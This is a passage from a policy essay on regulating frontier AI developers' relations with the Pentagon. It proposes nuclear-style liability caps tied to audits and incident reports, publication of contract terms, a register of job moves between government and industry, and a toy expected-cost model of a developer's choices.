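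Buying shares in a developer is a poor substitute, since a shareholder doesn't get a copy of the model. A Senate panel wants safeguards on the Pentagon's stakes in companies, along with an oversight board and required briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

### Liability protection with conditions

Congress could limit developers' liability and ask for safety measures in return. Nuclear power is the best precedent. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies wouldn't build plants if one accident could ruin them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government promised another $500 million per accident and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The system now works like this:

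1. The owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Beyond that the owners owe nothing more, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

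In return, owners must hold a federal license and accept inspections. After a serious enough accident, they also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Sharing the cost of a major accident gives each reactor owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, and the second layer of coverage, which the owners would fund together, has never been needed.

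An AI version would need a much larger share from each company, because there are so few frontier developers. Six companies paying $158 million each would raise $948 million, less than the $1 billion in property damage that counted as a "critical harm" in the Illinois bill OpenAI supported. At $5 billion each, they would raise $30 billion. Anthropic could probably pay that over several years, but a start-up couldn't, so the shares would have to rise with revenue to avoid keeping out new competitors.

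The conditions could be an annual outside audit, prompt reports of serious incidents and an expiry date. A developer that skipped an audit or hid an incident would lose the cap. These duties would be enforceable, unlike those in the White House accord. An earlier Senate bill, Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, would have given developers some immunity when professionals use their models, in return for publishing technical documents, a much lighter condition than an audit. Some Democrats instead want to increase developers' liability. In October one House member proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

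The cap is the main problem. Japan estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would come to about 8 trillion yen, then roughly $70 billion, more than four times what Price-Anderson would provide. Victims or taxpayers would bear the rest, so the cap subsidizes the worst accidents. The expiry date may not help much either, because Congress first wrote the act to last ten years and has kept extending it, most recently until the end of 2065.

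Lawsuits also discourage frank incident reports, because the other side can use them as evidence. Aviation law addresses this by barring federal investigators' conclusions about a crash from damages suits but allowing the underlying facts. A similar rule could work for AI, though classified deployments would need auditors with clearances, and the public would have to trust reports it couldn't read.

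Such a law would also change the developers' bargain with the state. If every company that meets the conditions gets the protection, officials can't withhold it from one that refuses a military contract.

### Publishing contracts and job moves

The public knows some of the Pentagon's terms with AI companies only because The Intercept sued for records. A disclosure rule would help Congress see what the government has given up or obtained. It would also help developers, because a company that knew a rival had kept control of its safety filters could ask for the same.

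Some secrecy is justified, since describing how a filter works could help an enemy get around it. But clauses on permitted uses or liability for damage rarely carry that risk, so Congress could require the Pentagon to publish them and show the rest to the defense committees. The 2026 defense act already requires something similar for waivers of the autonomous weapons directive. The Pentagon must explain each waiver to the committees within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that can have a classified annex.

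Job moves between government and industry should also be disclosed, because an official who hopes for a job with a supplier has a reason to go easy on it. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after retiring as director of the National Security Agency. A year later the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise on technology. These appointments are not evidence of wrongdoing, and they give both sides expertise they need.

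Generals and senior civilians already cannot lobby the department for one or two years after leaving, though they may take a job with a supplier. The Senate bill has a section on such restrictions. Longer bans would discourage AI experts from entering government, so a public register of job moves, listing the contracts each person had worked on, seems a better first step.

### How two remedies would change a developer's choice

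In the earlier example, accepting the government's terms costs a developer $400 million. Refusing carries a 0.3 chance of $2 billion in damage, an expected cost of $600 million, so the developer accepts.

If a stricter evidence rule cut the chance of judges upholding the penalty from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of punishment, q, would fall from 0.3 to 0.12. Refusing would then cost $240 million on average, which is low enough that the developer would refuse.

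A statutory limit on weapons and surveillance would mainly lower C, the cost of the alliance, because staff and customers would have less to object to. If C fell from $1 billion to $700 million, accepting would cost only $100 million. The developer would accept under either evidence rule and would have much less reason to resent it.

The size of each change is a guess, but the directions suggest that the two remedies should be adopted together. The military could lose a supplier if the evidence rule were adopted without the statutory limit, but the limit alone would not stop officials from threatening a company over the next disagreement.

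Interchangeable suppliers weaken the effect of the evidence rule. If having a spare model made officials more likely to punish a refusal, raising the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, q would go from 0.12 back up to 0.18. Refusing would then cost $360 million, only slightly less than accepting.
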